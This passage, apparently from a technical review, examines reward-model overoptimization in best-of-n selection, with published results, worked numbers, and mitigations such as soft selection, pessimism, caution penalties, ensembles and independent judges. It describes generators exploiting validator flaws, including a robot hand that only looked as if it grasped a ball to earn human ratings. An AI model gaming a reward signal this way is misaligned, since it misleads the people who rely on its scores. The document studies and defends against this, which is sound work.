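The coefficient $a$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $b$ sets how soon it turns down. Quality peaks at $a^2/4b$, when $d = a/2b$. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for pools of up to 1,000 candidates. It then correctly predicted the results for pools of up to 60,000, which is better evidence than a good fit to data they already had.

With invented coefficients of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, for example, the curve peaks at $d = 2$. This is a KL divergence of $d^2 = 4$ nats, which corresponds to about 147 candidates.

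| Candidates | KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The curve is quite flat near its peak. Sixteen candidates achieve 90% of the largest possible gain, and 1,000 candidates lose only 5% of it. Even 60,000 candidates, about 400 times the best number, keep two-thirds of the gain. Quality would fall to that of a single draw at about 24 million candidates. On a curve like this, oversampling wastes a lot of computation well before it seriously reduces quality.

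The best pool size is very sensitive to the coefficients, though. If $b$ were 0.20 instead of 0.25, the peak would move from 147 candidates to about 1,400. A developer who kept using 147 would still get 96% of the new maximum, so the exact pool size matters less than this shift suggests.

The smooth curve is an average over many prompts, and results for a single prompt can jump around. Gao and colleagues show what a validator with 12 million parameters chose when the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?":

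| Candidates | Answer chosen | Validator's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The validator's score never falls, because a larger pool still contains all the earlier candidates. The gold score falls, then recovers.

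### Larger validators, more data and larger generators

The answers chosen by larger validators reached higher gold scores, and $b$ fell smoothly, roughly logarithmically with the number of validator parameters.

More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, validators of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating a small dataset did not solve this. Averaged over validator sizes, the loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes through the same 2,000, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 different comparisons, compared with 0.693 for guessing.

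Gao and colleagues compared generators of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between the validator's score and the gold score was also nearly the same, although they had expected the larger generator to exploit the validator's flaws sooner. The larger generator gained less from selection because its answers were already better. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models are far weaker than current ones.

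### Selection compared with training

A developer can also use the validator's score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which changes the generator. Gao and colleagues fitted a slightly different curve here, $R(d) = d(a - b\log d)$. Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve quality and to damage it, so they concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. The methods looked more alike at equal validator scores, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold score. Adding a penalty for KL divergence had about the same effect as stopping training early.

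The amount of quality lost varies across later training experiments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar rise and fall with DPO and two related methods, which train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports on models trained with scores from rubrics, or lists of grading criteria. In one medical test, the gold score peaked at 31.2% and then fell to about 28%, while the training score kept rising to 72%. In a science test, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

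Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found almost no decline in the gold score. They trained generators of one to two billion parameters with a KL penalty, and the gold score leveled off while the validator's score kept rising. By the end, 41% to 66% of the increase in the validator's score had no matching increase in the gold score, but the gold score had fallen by at most 0.1 standard deviations. They attribute the small decline to the penalty, which limits how far the generator can drift.

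### How much the training data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They start from an idealized model in which output qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.

A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ outputs. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of them are possible answers to a new prompt. Even a validator that had learned everything about these outputs could do no better than pick the best of roughly $2pM$, and the best of many normal draws improves only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. Independently of the data, a selection method that stays within $K$ nats of the generator can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Together, these limits give

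$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

For example, if $p$ is one in a thousand, the gain is at most 3.6 standard deviations with 300,000 comparisons and 4.2 with 3 million, so ten times as much data raises the limit by only 17%.

Aouad and colleagues then tested this growth rate on real models. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the validators had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the validators on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, then used them to choose from pools of up to 8,192 candidates on 128 new prompts. For each validator, they recorded the gain at the best pool size.

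This peak gain closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the 0.6-billion-parameter validator, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. But $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and its difference from $\sqrt{\log M}$ was not statistically significant. The advantage of $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ was clearer with the two larger validators, at least when the labels were free of noise. Returns therefore diminish sharply, but the exact formula is less certain. According to the fitted law, going from 600 comparisons to about 10,000 improves the peak as much as going from 10,000 to 300,000.

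In theory, the KL divergence should grow like $\log(pM)$. Best-of-n has a divergence of about $\log n - 1$, so the number of candidates should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons, $M$. However, the explicit scheme that Aouad and colleagues construct supports growth only in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$. A developer with ten times as much training data could therefore justify a pool three to ten times as large.

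This rule doesn't give the starting value, because nobody knows $p$ for a real task. The fits test only the height of the peak, not its location. Real validators also learn features that carry over between outputs, which the idealized model leaves out. A developer still has to measure to find the best pool size, but can expect it to rise when the validator gets more data.

Wang and colleagues also found that more training data helps in best-of-n. With 64 candidates, they compared the increases in the validator's score and the gold score on the same scale. For validators trained on 5,000 comparisons, 42% of the increase in the validator's score was not matched by an increase in the gold score. This share fell to 25% with 20,000 comparisons and 17% with 80,000. The rest of the increase was real improvement, so choosing among 64 candidates helped even with the weakest validators.

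They also tested whether a generator exploits a validator more when both are built from the same family of base models. Validators scored outputs from their own family 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations too high relative to other validators. But this difference was already present with one candidate and hardly changed as the pool grew to 256. The amount of training data mattered much more than being from the same family.

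### What a gold model can't show

All of these gold-model experiments measure the loss of quality with another model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out a second problem, the difference between the labels and what people want. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human ratings to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. A validator that predicted those ratings perfectly would still give the fake grasp a high score, and a gold model trained on them would show no loss.

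The riddle shows the same problem on a small scale. The usual answer is a sponge, but the gold model scored a pothole higher. It also rated the choice from 30,000 candidates above the choice from ten, though most people would probably disagree.

The gold model may also make the same mistakes as the validators. In the 2022 experiment, both used the GPT-3 architecture, and the validators were trained only on the gold model's labels. If both overrate the same kind of answer, selection can favor it without lowering the gold score, and the experiment will underestimate the loss of quality. The experiment can also overestimate the loss, if the validator is right where the gold model is wrong. The error is harder to judge with large pools, because they are more likely to include unusual answers, on which the gold model itself may be unreliable.

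Some researchers have checked their gold models against other models. Wang and colleagues averaged two gold models, which agreed with each other on 91.4% of 444 test pairs. Two judges from an unrelated model family agreed with the gold verdict on 85.4% and 86.4%. This agreement makes it less likely that the results depend on the quirks of one model, but all the judges are language models. Aouad and colleagues list a test with human preferences as future work.

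The shape of the curve is probably more reliable than its numbers. Cobbe and colleagues also found a rise and then a fall, using an answer key to measure it. But a developer can't use the peak in a gold-model study to predict the pool size at which human ratings would peak.

### When the validator guides the search

With answer keys, experimenters can check a validator's choices without relying on another judge. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) used them in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* to study a validator that decides which unfinished solutions the generator should continue, a more demanding role than choosing among finished ones. At each step, the generator writes several continuations, the validator scores them, and only the highest-scoring ones are kept.

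One experiment compared the coverage of validator-guided search with that of plain repeated sampling, using two 7-billion-parameter generators. On GSM8K, search with a step-level validator was more than 20 percentage points ahead when each method produced one finished solution. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it was about 5 points worse. On the harder MATH problems, search with a validator trained on final outcomes lost its lead at four solutions and was about 20 points behind at 32.

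The comparison favored search, which wrote about eight continuations at each step for every solution it finished, so repeated sampling won with much less computation. Search did worse because the validator can discard every promising path early on, and search can't recover them. Independent samples don't depend on the validator in this way. Yu and colleagues examined problems that search had failed to solve and found that the validator had discarded every promising path in 77% to 89% of them.

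Search with the outcome-trained validator fell furthest behind repeated sampling on the problems where guidance would have been most useful. The table compares the two methods on MATH, which has five levels of difficulty, with DeepSeekMath 7B as the generator.

| Finished solutions | Easiest problems (level 1) | Hardest problems (level 5) | Level 5, with none in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +11.6 points | +7.0 points | +1.2 points |
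| 32 | −3.1 points | −23.9 points | −32.8 points |

Coverage from search still rose as the number of solutions grew, but more slowly than coverage from repeated sampling. In a separate test, the researchers kept eight paths at each step and increased the number of continuations the validator chose from, which is closer to enlarging the pool in best-of-n. In that test, coverage stayed flat or declined.

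The experiment shows that using a validator earlier and more often gives its mistakes more influence. It doesn't show that repeated sampling would give a user better answers, because without an exact check, a validator would still have to pick one of the 32 solutions.

### Experiments that found no decline

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) looked for declines using 13 real reward models as validators and five benchmarks with checkable answers, covering math, science, general knowledge, code and instruction following. Four generators each produced 32 responses to every prompt. For each of the 65 pairs of reward model and benchmark, they checked whether the eighth of responses that the validator scored highest were correct less often than average.

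This happened in six combinations, all of them on MBPP+, a set of Python exercises. The validator Eurus-RM-7B did best with two candidates, and its score was 5.9 percentage points lower with 32. Three others made the results worse from the start. Choosing from 32 programs instead of taking one at random lowered the score by 7.6 points with Nemotron-340B, 16.5 with Starling-7B and 17.1 with InternLM2-7B. Nemotron is by far the largest of these validators, so size alone does not prevent failure on a particular task.

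Gui and colleagues also drew 256 answers per problem from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH500 and GSM8K. With normal inputs, none of the four validators showed a statistically clear decline. But when one of them, Tulu-3 8B, received the MATH500 answers without the questions, its accuracy peaked at four candidates and was 6.0 points lower at 256. The clear decline disappeared when the researchers hid the question but kept the usual conversation format, so the change of format may have done more harm than the missing question. A developer could make the same formatting mistake by accident.

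A test with 256 candidates is weak evidence about larger pools, though. Cobbe and colleagues' validator would have passed it, because accuracy kept rising until the pool reached 400 candidates. Gui and colleagues prove that testing a finite pool can never rule out a decline in larger ones.

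## Ways to limit overoptimization

The most direct way to limit overoptimization is to draw fewer candidates. This also saves compute, but too small a pool misses real improvements. Developers can't find the best pool size from the validator's scores alone, because the selected output's score keeps rising as the pool grows. They need some measurements of true quality, which most of the more elaborate methods also require.

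### Setting the pool size from labeled outputs

HedgeTune, the tuning method of Khalaf and colleagues, starts from a sample of outputs that each have a validator score and a true score. The true scores can come from an answer key, from people, or from a larger model that would be too expensive to run on every candidate. The method then takes three steps:

1. It replaces each validator score with its percentile $u$, from 0 to 1.
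2. It records how true quality $q(u)$ changes along that scale.
3. It finds the pool size $n$ at which average quality stops rising, by solving

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

The left side is the slope of the quality curve. The factor $1+n\log u$ is positive only above the percentile $e^{-1/n}$, which is the 99th for a pool of 100. Enlarging a pool of 100 therefore helps only if outputs in the top 1% are better, on a weighted average, than those ranked below.

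In the earlier example, one output in 1,000 is wrong but outscores everything else. The solution is $n = 9.4$, so HedgeTune would draw nine candidates and answer correctly 98.9% of the time. This assumes that the developer knows the exact frequencies. A random sample of 500 labeled outputs would probably contain none of the bad ones, and HedgeTune would then set no limit on the number of candidates.

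Khalaf and colleagues tested HedgeTune on small validators with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labeled by a gold model. The gold model also scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. HedgeTune found the peak where quality rose and then fell. Few developers could obtain that many true scores, and the test doesn't show how few would be enough. HedgeTune also searches for a single turning point, but there may be more than one if the validator has several blind spots. Plotting the whole curve from the same labeled outputs avoids that problem.

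### Choosing at random among high scorers

Soft best-of-n keeps the large pool but doesn't always return the top candidate. It picks candidate $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda v_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda v_j}}$$

where $v_i$ is the candidate's score and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the choice favors high scores. At $\lambda = 0$ the choice is purely random, and as $\lambda$ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n.

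Suppose a pool of 1,000 contains one wrong candidate that scores 1.0, 500 correct ones that score 0.9, and 499 wrong ones that score 0.5:

| $\lambda$ | Chance of returning a correct candidate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 20 | 98.5% |
| 100 | 2% |
| No limit (best-of-n) | 0% |

The middle setting works because the correct candidates greatly outnumber the overrated one. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also finds, in a simplified mathematical model, that an intermediate setting gives the lowest error for a fixed number of samples. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) found in experiments that soft selection could limit overoptimization when the reward model was weak.

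HedgeTune can also set $\lambda$. It raises $\lambda$ until score percentile and true quality are no longer correlated among the returned outputs, because a stronger preference for high scores would then no longer help. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues made a validator exact except at the top of its scale, where higher scores meant lower quality. Even when this affected only the top 5% of outputs, tuned soft selection gave about 10% higher true quality than best-of-n with around 50 or more candidates. With their trained validators, tuned soft selection reached the peak of the quality curve and avoided the later fall. When the validator was wrong across its whole scale, the best $\lambda$ was zero, which means ignoring the validator.

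A test on robots shows more modest gains. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The model generated 75 short action sequences at a time, and a physics simulator with deliberate errors scored them. The table shows how often the robot completed its task without breaking a safety rule. Without selection, it did so 43.8% of the time.

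| Error in the simulator | Highest score | Best soft setting |
|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% |

Each error needed a different setting, and the researchers chose the best of four settings using the same episodes they report, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated. The first two soft results exceed the 49.8% that highest-score selection reached with an error-free simulator. This could be due to chance or to a weakness in the score itself, which covers only the next five control steps.

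Best-of-Poisson, also from Khalaf and colleagues, makes the pool size random. The system draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds 1, generates that many candidates and returns the highest-scoring candidate. With $\mu = 0.5$, it generates 1.5 candidates on average, and 61% of prompts get just one. A developer can therefore apply weaker selection than best-of-2 does, which might suit a very poor validator.

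For a given KL divergence, the highest possible average score comes from multiplying each output's probability by $e^{\lambda v}$ and rescaling. Nobody can sample from that distribution directly, because the rescaling requires a sum over every possible output. The main advantage of best-of-Poisson is that, if the scores are percentiles, it achieves the same average score with at most 0.007 nats more divergence. But a higher validator score doesn't guarantee higher true quality. In the experiments, quality under best-of-Poisson also rose and then collapsed as $\mu$ grew, so it still needs HedgeTune or another way to set $\mu$.

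### Penalizing unusual outputs

A validator is less reliable on outputs unlike those it learned from. Regularized best-of-n therefore subtracts a penalty from the score and returns the candidate with the largest

$$v(x,y) - \beta\, d(y)$$

where $d(y)$ is the penalty and $\beta$ sets its strength. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, compared three penalties. Mistral 7B wrote 128 candidates per prompt, and five validators each chose from them on three datasets of instructions and conversations. A sixth reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, then compared each choice with that of ordinary best-of-n. A win rate of 50% means that the penalty made no difference overall.

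| Penalty | Lowest win rate in 15 tests | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability of the output | 13.9% | 50.0% |
| Average distance from the other candidates | 49.0% | 62.2% |
| One divided by the output's length | 49.9% | 54.8% |

When the system must return one definite output, a KL limit becomes a log-probability penalty. This penalty never helped. The researchers tuned its coefficient $\beta$ on separate prompts and ended up with the smallest available value in all 15 tests.

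The distance penalty uses an embedding model, which represents each text as a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. Most of its win rates were close to 50%. Its highest, 62.2%, came from a harmlessness test in which the validator's scores were almost uninformative, correlating at only 0.09 with the judge's. In that test, a random candidate beat best-of-n 52.7% of the time, and the candidate most similar to the others beat it 57.4% of the time.

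The length penalty takes little compute and rarely did harm, but it favors longer answers. Its small gains might partly reflect a bias toward length in the judge, which is also a reward model.

Ichihara and colleagues also support the use of penalties with a proof that maximizing a penalized score is equivalent to maximizing the score after an adversary has lowered it within certain limits. The proof covers versions of the rules that choose at random, but the random version of the log-probability rule won only 1.4% to 42.3% of its comparisons. They suggest that the validators' real errors may have exceeded the limits the theorem assumes.

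### A guarantee for large pools

Huang and colleagues designed a method called InferenceTimePessimism whose guarantee doesn't weaken as the pool grows. It gives each candidate a weight

$$w(y) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{v(x,y)-t}{\beta}\right)$$

where $t$ is a threshold and $\beta$ again controls the caution. The method works as follows:

1. Draw $n$ candidates and score them.
2. Find the threshold $t$ at which the weights average exactly 1.
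3. Go through the candidates in order and accept each with probability $w(y)/M$, where $M = (R-t)/\beta$ is the weight of a candidate with the highest possible score, $R$. Return the first one accepted.

Suppose four candidates score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the threshold is 0.5 and the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3. Since $M$ is 5, the system accepts the third candidate with 20% probability and the fourth with 60%. Raising $\beta$ to 0.3 lowers the threshold to 0.2, and the acceptance probabilities become 0%, 25%, 50% and 75%, in order. If the system rejects every candidate, the theoretical version returns one more random draw. Huang and colleagues used best-of-n as the fallback instead in their main comparison across pool sizes.

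Under best-of-n, a rare mistake can become up to $n$ times as likely as in a single draw. Under InferenceTimePessimism the limit is about $M$ times, and $M$ settles at a fixed value as the pool grows. Once the pool is large enough, the shortfall in true quality is at most, up to a constant factor,

$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2} + \beta C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the validator's typical error and $C$ describes how far the generator is from the better generator it is compared with. With the values used earlier for best-of-n, $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the best $\beta$ is about 0.003 and the three terms add up to 0.09. The corresponding sum for best-of-n was 0.20 with 100 candidates and 1.00 with 10,000. InferenceTimePessimism needs at least several hundred candidates to reach 0.09, and a developer has to tune $\beta$ because $C$ and $\varepsilon$ are unknown.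 The guarantee is also only a lower bound on quality, so quality that starts above the bound can still fall as the pool grows.

Huang and colleagues tested the method with 8,192 candidates per question. These are the percentage changes in GSM8K accuracy compared with a single answer from the generator, Phi-3-Mini:

| Validator | Best-of-n | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
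| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The method prevented a loss with the weakest validator and made little difference with the two strongest. On the other benchmarks it usually had the higher average, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favored the method, because the researchers tuned $\beta$ but kept best-of-n at 8,192 candidates. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reports that best-of-n with a well-chosen pool size mostly did better in practice, either in quality or in the number of samples it needed. Block co-wrote both papers.

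Sriraman and Block propose a simpler rule. The system draws $N$ candidates, keeps the top $N/M$ by score and returns one of those at random, with $M$ set by the developer. Its performance guarantee doesn't weaken as $N$ grows. In the one-in-1,000 example with $M = 10$, a pool of ten gives ordinary best-of-10, which is right 98.9% of the time. A pool of 10,000 gives a random pick from the top 1,000, about ten of which are bad, so it is right 99% of the time. Best-of-n with 10,000 candidates would almost always be wrong. The rule removes the danger of a large pool, but the additional 9,990 candidates raise accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point.

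They also prove that best-of-n with a well-tuned $n$ is close to optimal when success is measured by win rate, the probability that the chosen output beats an ordinary one. Their own rule also needs tuning, and they expect best-of-n to remain dominant wherever developers don't need protection against sampling too many outputs.

### Lowering scores for unfamiliar outputs

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that methods like InferenceTimePessimism are too conservative. Such methods limit how far the whole distribution of outputs can move, so they hold back every unusual output equally, including those that really are better. Their alternative, caution, estimates separately for each candidate how unfamiliar it is to the validator:

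1. They choose a layer partway through the validator and record the numbers it computes for each output. These numbers, written $T(x,y)$, are the target.
2. They train a small second network, $P$, to predict the target. The training data are ordinary outputs from the generator and need no labels.
3. At selection time, they subtract the squared prediction error from the validator's score:

$$v(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y)-T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

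The second network should predict well for familiar outputs and badly for unfamiliar ones. Reinforcement learning researchers have used the same signal as a reward instead of a penalty, to encourage an agent to explore places it hasn't seen. The penalty takes about as much computation as the score.

In one example with 1,000 candidates, the validator gave its highest score to a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format. The penalty moved that answer to 996th place. On another question, a short, correct answer rose from 976th to first.

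Yu and colleagues tested caution with a small generator, Llama 3.2 3B, and the weak OASST validator, which together make overoptimization easy to produce. They trained the second network only on GSM8K problems. The table gives the peak accuracy over all pool sizes, then the accuracy with 512 candidates. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult, mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks.

| How the system chose | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
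|---|---|---|---|
| Validator alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Validator with caution | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Caution penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution beat best-of-n even at the pool size where best-of-n did best, which InferenceTimePessimism generally had difficulty doing. Caution also reduced the decline at larger pool sizes from 7.7 points to 1.5. On BIG-Bench Hard, it prevented more than half of the collapse.

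The method in the bottom row ignores the validator's score and returns the most familiar-looking candidate. It did best on both harder benchmarks, so combining the penalty with this validator's score was worse there than ignoring the score. Ichihara and colleagues' harmlessness test showed something similar. Accuracies on the harder benchmarks are also very low, and the example suggests that caution works partly by favoring answers in the expected format. Caution might therefore help less with a validator that already checked the format.

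The penalty's design matters more than its strength. On GSM8K with 512 candidates, accuracy stayed between 79.8% and 81.0% when the penalty made up at least 60% of the combined weight. Replacing the validator's internal numbers with those of a random network lowered the best accuracy to 74.9%. A larger second network predicted the target more accurately but generally led to worse selections, because it was also accurate on strange outputs and so no longer singled them out.

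If the generator often makes an error that the validator fails to detect, the second network's training data will include that error, so the penalty for unfamiliar answers will be small. The penalty can also lead to an excellent answer being rejected because it takes an unusual approach.

### Combining several validators

A rule based on one validator's predictions offers limited protection. Khattar and colleagues discarded every action that their simulator predicted to be unsafe and chose the highest-scoring action from the rest. The number of unsafe choices still rose from 95 to 161 as the pool grew from five to 75 actions, because the larger pool contained more dangerous actions that the simulator wrongly predicted to be safe. Detecting these actions requires information beyond the simulator's predictions.

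Another validator is one possible source. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained a group of reward models and compared three ways to combine their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose three validators score two candidates:

| Candidate | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus variance |
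|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.90, 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.65, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The plain average favors A, and the other two rules favor B. These more cautious rules choose wrongly if A is a good answer that one validator misjudged, but correctly if two validators overrated it. Taking the lowest score protects against overrating as long as at least one validator gets the candidate right. If all three share the mistake, no combination of their scores will reveal it.

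Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found this limit in practice in 2023. Their ensembles reduced reward hacking without eliminating it, as Yu and colleagues report. The other objection to ensembles is that they take additional memory and compute, even when the members differ only in a small set of added weights. Zhang, Ton and colleagues make this point in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), and look for a way to estimate uncertainty from a single reward model instead.

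*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) extends HedgeTune from one setting to several. The method applies the soft best-of-n formula to a weighted sum of the models' scores, which can include the generator's own log-probability. It fits the weights on a small set of prompts with known true scores, repeatedly adjusting them in the direction that raises the average true score of the chosen outputs. Weights can be negative, so a validator that usually prefers the worse answer can still be useful.

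Wang and colleagues also calculate how much shared errors cost. They consider questions with two possible answers and $m$ equally good validators, whose evidence for the right answer averages 1 and has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the correlation between any two validators is $\eta$, the best combination is right with probability

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{m}{\sigma^2\,(1+\eta(m-1))}}\right)$$

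where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. With $\sigma = 1$, a single validator is right 84% of the time. Five independent ones would be right 98.7% of the time, but with a correlation of 0.4, about what Kohli measured between judges, they reach 91.7%, and no number of them could exceed 94.3%. Strong selection may make matters worse than an average correlation suggests, since a large pool will turn up whichever outputs all the validators overrate.

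Fitted weights may also fail to carry over to new tasks. Khattar and colleagues used the method to rebalance their simulator's safety and progress scores. In one group of tasks, it raised safe completion from 70% to 86% when they selected the highest-scoring of 75 candidates. Across 57 tasks left out of the fitting, the safe completion rate barely changed for one type of simulator error and fell for another.

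### Retraining on the outputs that selection finds

A developer can also correct the validator's mistakes directly. The system selects outputs from large pools, people or an exact check label the winners, and the developer retrains the validator with these labels added. Labeling the winners finds the mistakes that affect selection. In the one-in-1,000 example, 100 random outputs have only about a 10% chance of including a bad one, while the winners from 100 pools of 1,000 would include about 63 bad ones. Both approaches use 100 labels, but the second requires generating and scoring 100,000 candidates.

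V-STaR provides some indirect support for training a validator on outputs it overrated. Its validator benefited from training data collected over three rounds, but those rounds involved retraining the generator, not selecting outputs that the validator overrated.

One round of retraining is unlikely to be enough. Once the validator recognizes the one-in-1,000 mistake, larger pools may expose another that occurs once in 10,000 outputs. Yu and colleagues make this argument against relying on better reward models in general. They write that examples of good answers are fairly easy to collect, but nobody can list every way to fool a validator. Retraining can raise the pool size at which quality begins to fall, but quality may still fall in larger pools. Retraining also changes the scores, so the developer has to choose the pool size, $\lambda$ or $\beta$ again.

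### A judge that takes no part in selection

To notice a decline, a developer needs a measure of quality that did not influence which candidates were chosen. For example, when Khattar and colleagues' robot had to place a frying pan, enlarging the pool of candidate actions from five to 75 raised the simulator's average score for the chosen actions from 0.119 to 0.196. An error-free simulator scored the actions chosen from the smaller pool at 0.004 and those chosen from the larger pool at −0.001.

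A second reward model can serve as the judge for text, as a gold model does in experiments. The developer draws one large pool of outputs for each of a few hundred prompts, has the judge score them, and calculates the judge's average score for the validator's top choice at each pool size. If the validator's score keeps rising while the judge's score falls, the pool is too large. Adding the judge to the ensemble would probably improve the choices, but selection would then also favor outputs that the judge overrates, so its scores would no longer be independent evidence. Tuning many settings to raise the judge's score has a weaker version of the same effect, so the final test should use new prompts and preferably another judge.

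Like a gold model, a judge that shares the validator's errors will understate the decline. Suppose it approves all correct answers, rejects ordinary wrong ones, and approves some share of the overrated one-in-1,000 outputs:

| Candidates | True success | Judge approves 60% of the bad outputs | Judge approves all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 96.2% | 100% |
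| 1,000 | 37% | 75% | 100% |

The first judge shows the decline but understates it by more than half. The second makes the system look perfect. Both judges would look almost perfect on a random sample of outputs.

A judge from a different model family may help, but Kohli's judges came from seven developers and still made many of the same mistakes. Individual judges also have their own weaknesses. Ichihara and colleagues used Eurus-RM-7B as their judge, but when Gui and colleagues used it as a validator, its choices on Python exercises were worse with 32 candidates than with two. An answer key, a fuller test suite or human readers are less likely to share a reward model's errors.

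Human judgments are most useful when people compare top-scoring outputs directly. A developer can show people the top-scoring output from a small pool and the one from a large pool for the same prompt, in random order and without the scores. It takes about 400 such comparisons to distinguish a 45% win rate for the larger pool from an even split.

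## Selection when no answer key exists

With known answers to even a few hundred questions, a developer can measure the validator's false acceptance rate and find the pool size at which accuracy peaks. Without known answers, the developer can see only how many answers the validator accepts, not how many of those are right.

Suppose a validator accepts 15% of a generator's answers to some hard questions, and would accept 80% of correct ones. This result fits very different situations:

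| Wrong answers accepted | Questions the generator solves | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 7% | 38% |
| 5% | 13% | 71% |
| 1% | 18% | 95% |

Running more questions through the same validator won't show which row is true. Agreement between several validators helps only if they don't make the same mistakes. Otherwise, the developer needs either people to check some of the answers or a set of similar questions with known answers.

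### Screening answers to unsolved questions

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) had no answer key for *UQ*, their benchmark of 500 questions that nobody had answered on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They started from about 3 million unanswered questions and kept those that were at least two years old, had many views and votes, and had no answers at all. Language models then removed unclear or easy questions, and human reviewers made the final choice. Some questions ask for a mathematical proof, and others ask for the title of a science fiction book given part of its plot.

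The validators are prompted language models, used mainly to rule out wrong answers before experts spend time on them. Nie and colleagues built them in three layers. The lowest layer consists of single checks, such as whether an answer is factually and logically correct. Another of these checks, cycle consistency, infers a question from the answer and compares it with the original. The middle layer repeats a check or has the model reconsider its verdict. The top layer combines verdicts by majority vote, by unanimous vote, or in a sequence where an answer must pass one check to reach the next.

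Requiring an answer to pass several checks makes a validator much stricter. If three independent checks each accept 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, 73% of the correct answers and 2.7% of the wrong ones will pass all three. The real improvement would be smaller, given how many mistakes Kohli's judges shared.

To test the validators, Nie and colleagues used 500 questions with known answers from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. Several models answered the questions, then judged one another's answers without seeing the key. From o3-mini to o4-mini to o3, accuracy at judging rose faster than accuracy at answering. This suggests a model may be useful as a validator on questions it can't yet solve.

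Accuracy can overstate a validator's usefulness here. When a generator is right 10% of the time, a validator that rejects every answer is 90% accurate but useless for selection. Some of the improvement could therefore come from stronger models rejecting more answers. Separate acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers would be more informative.

The validators' performance also carried over to 30 Stack Exchange questions with known answers, but wrong answers to unsolved questions may be harder to recognize.

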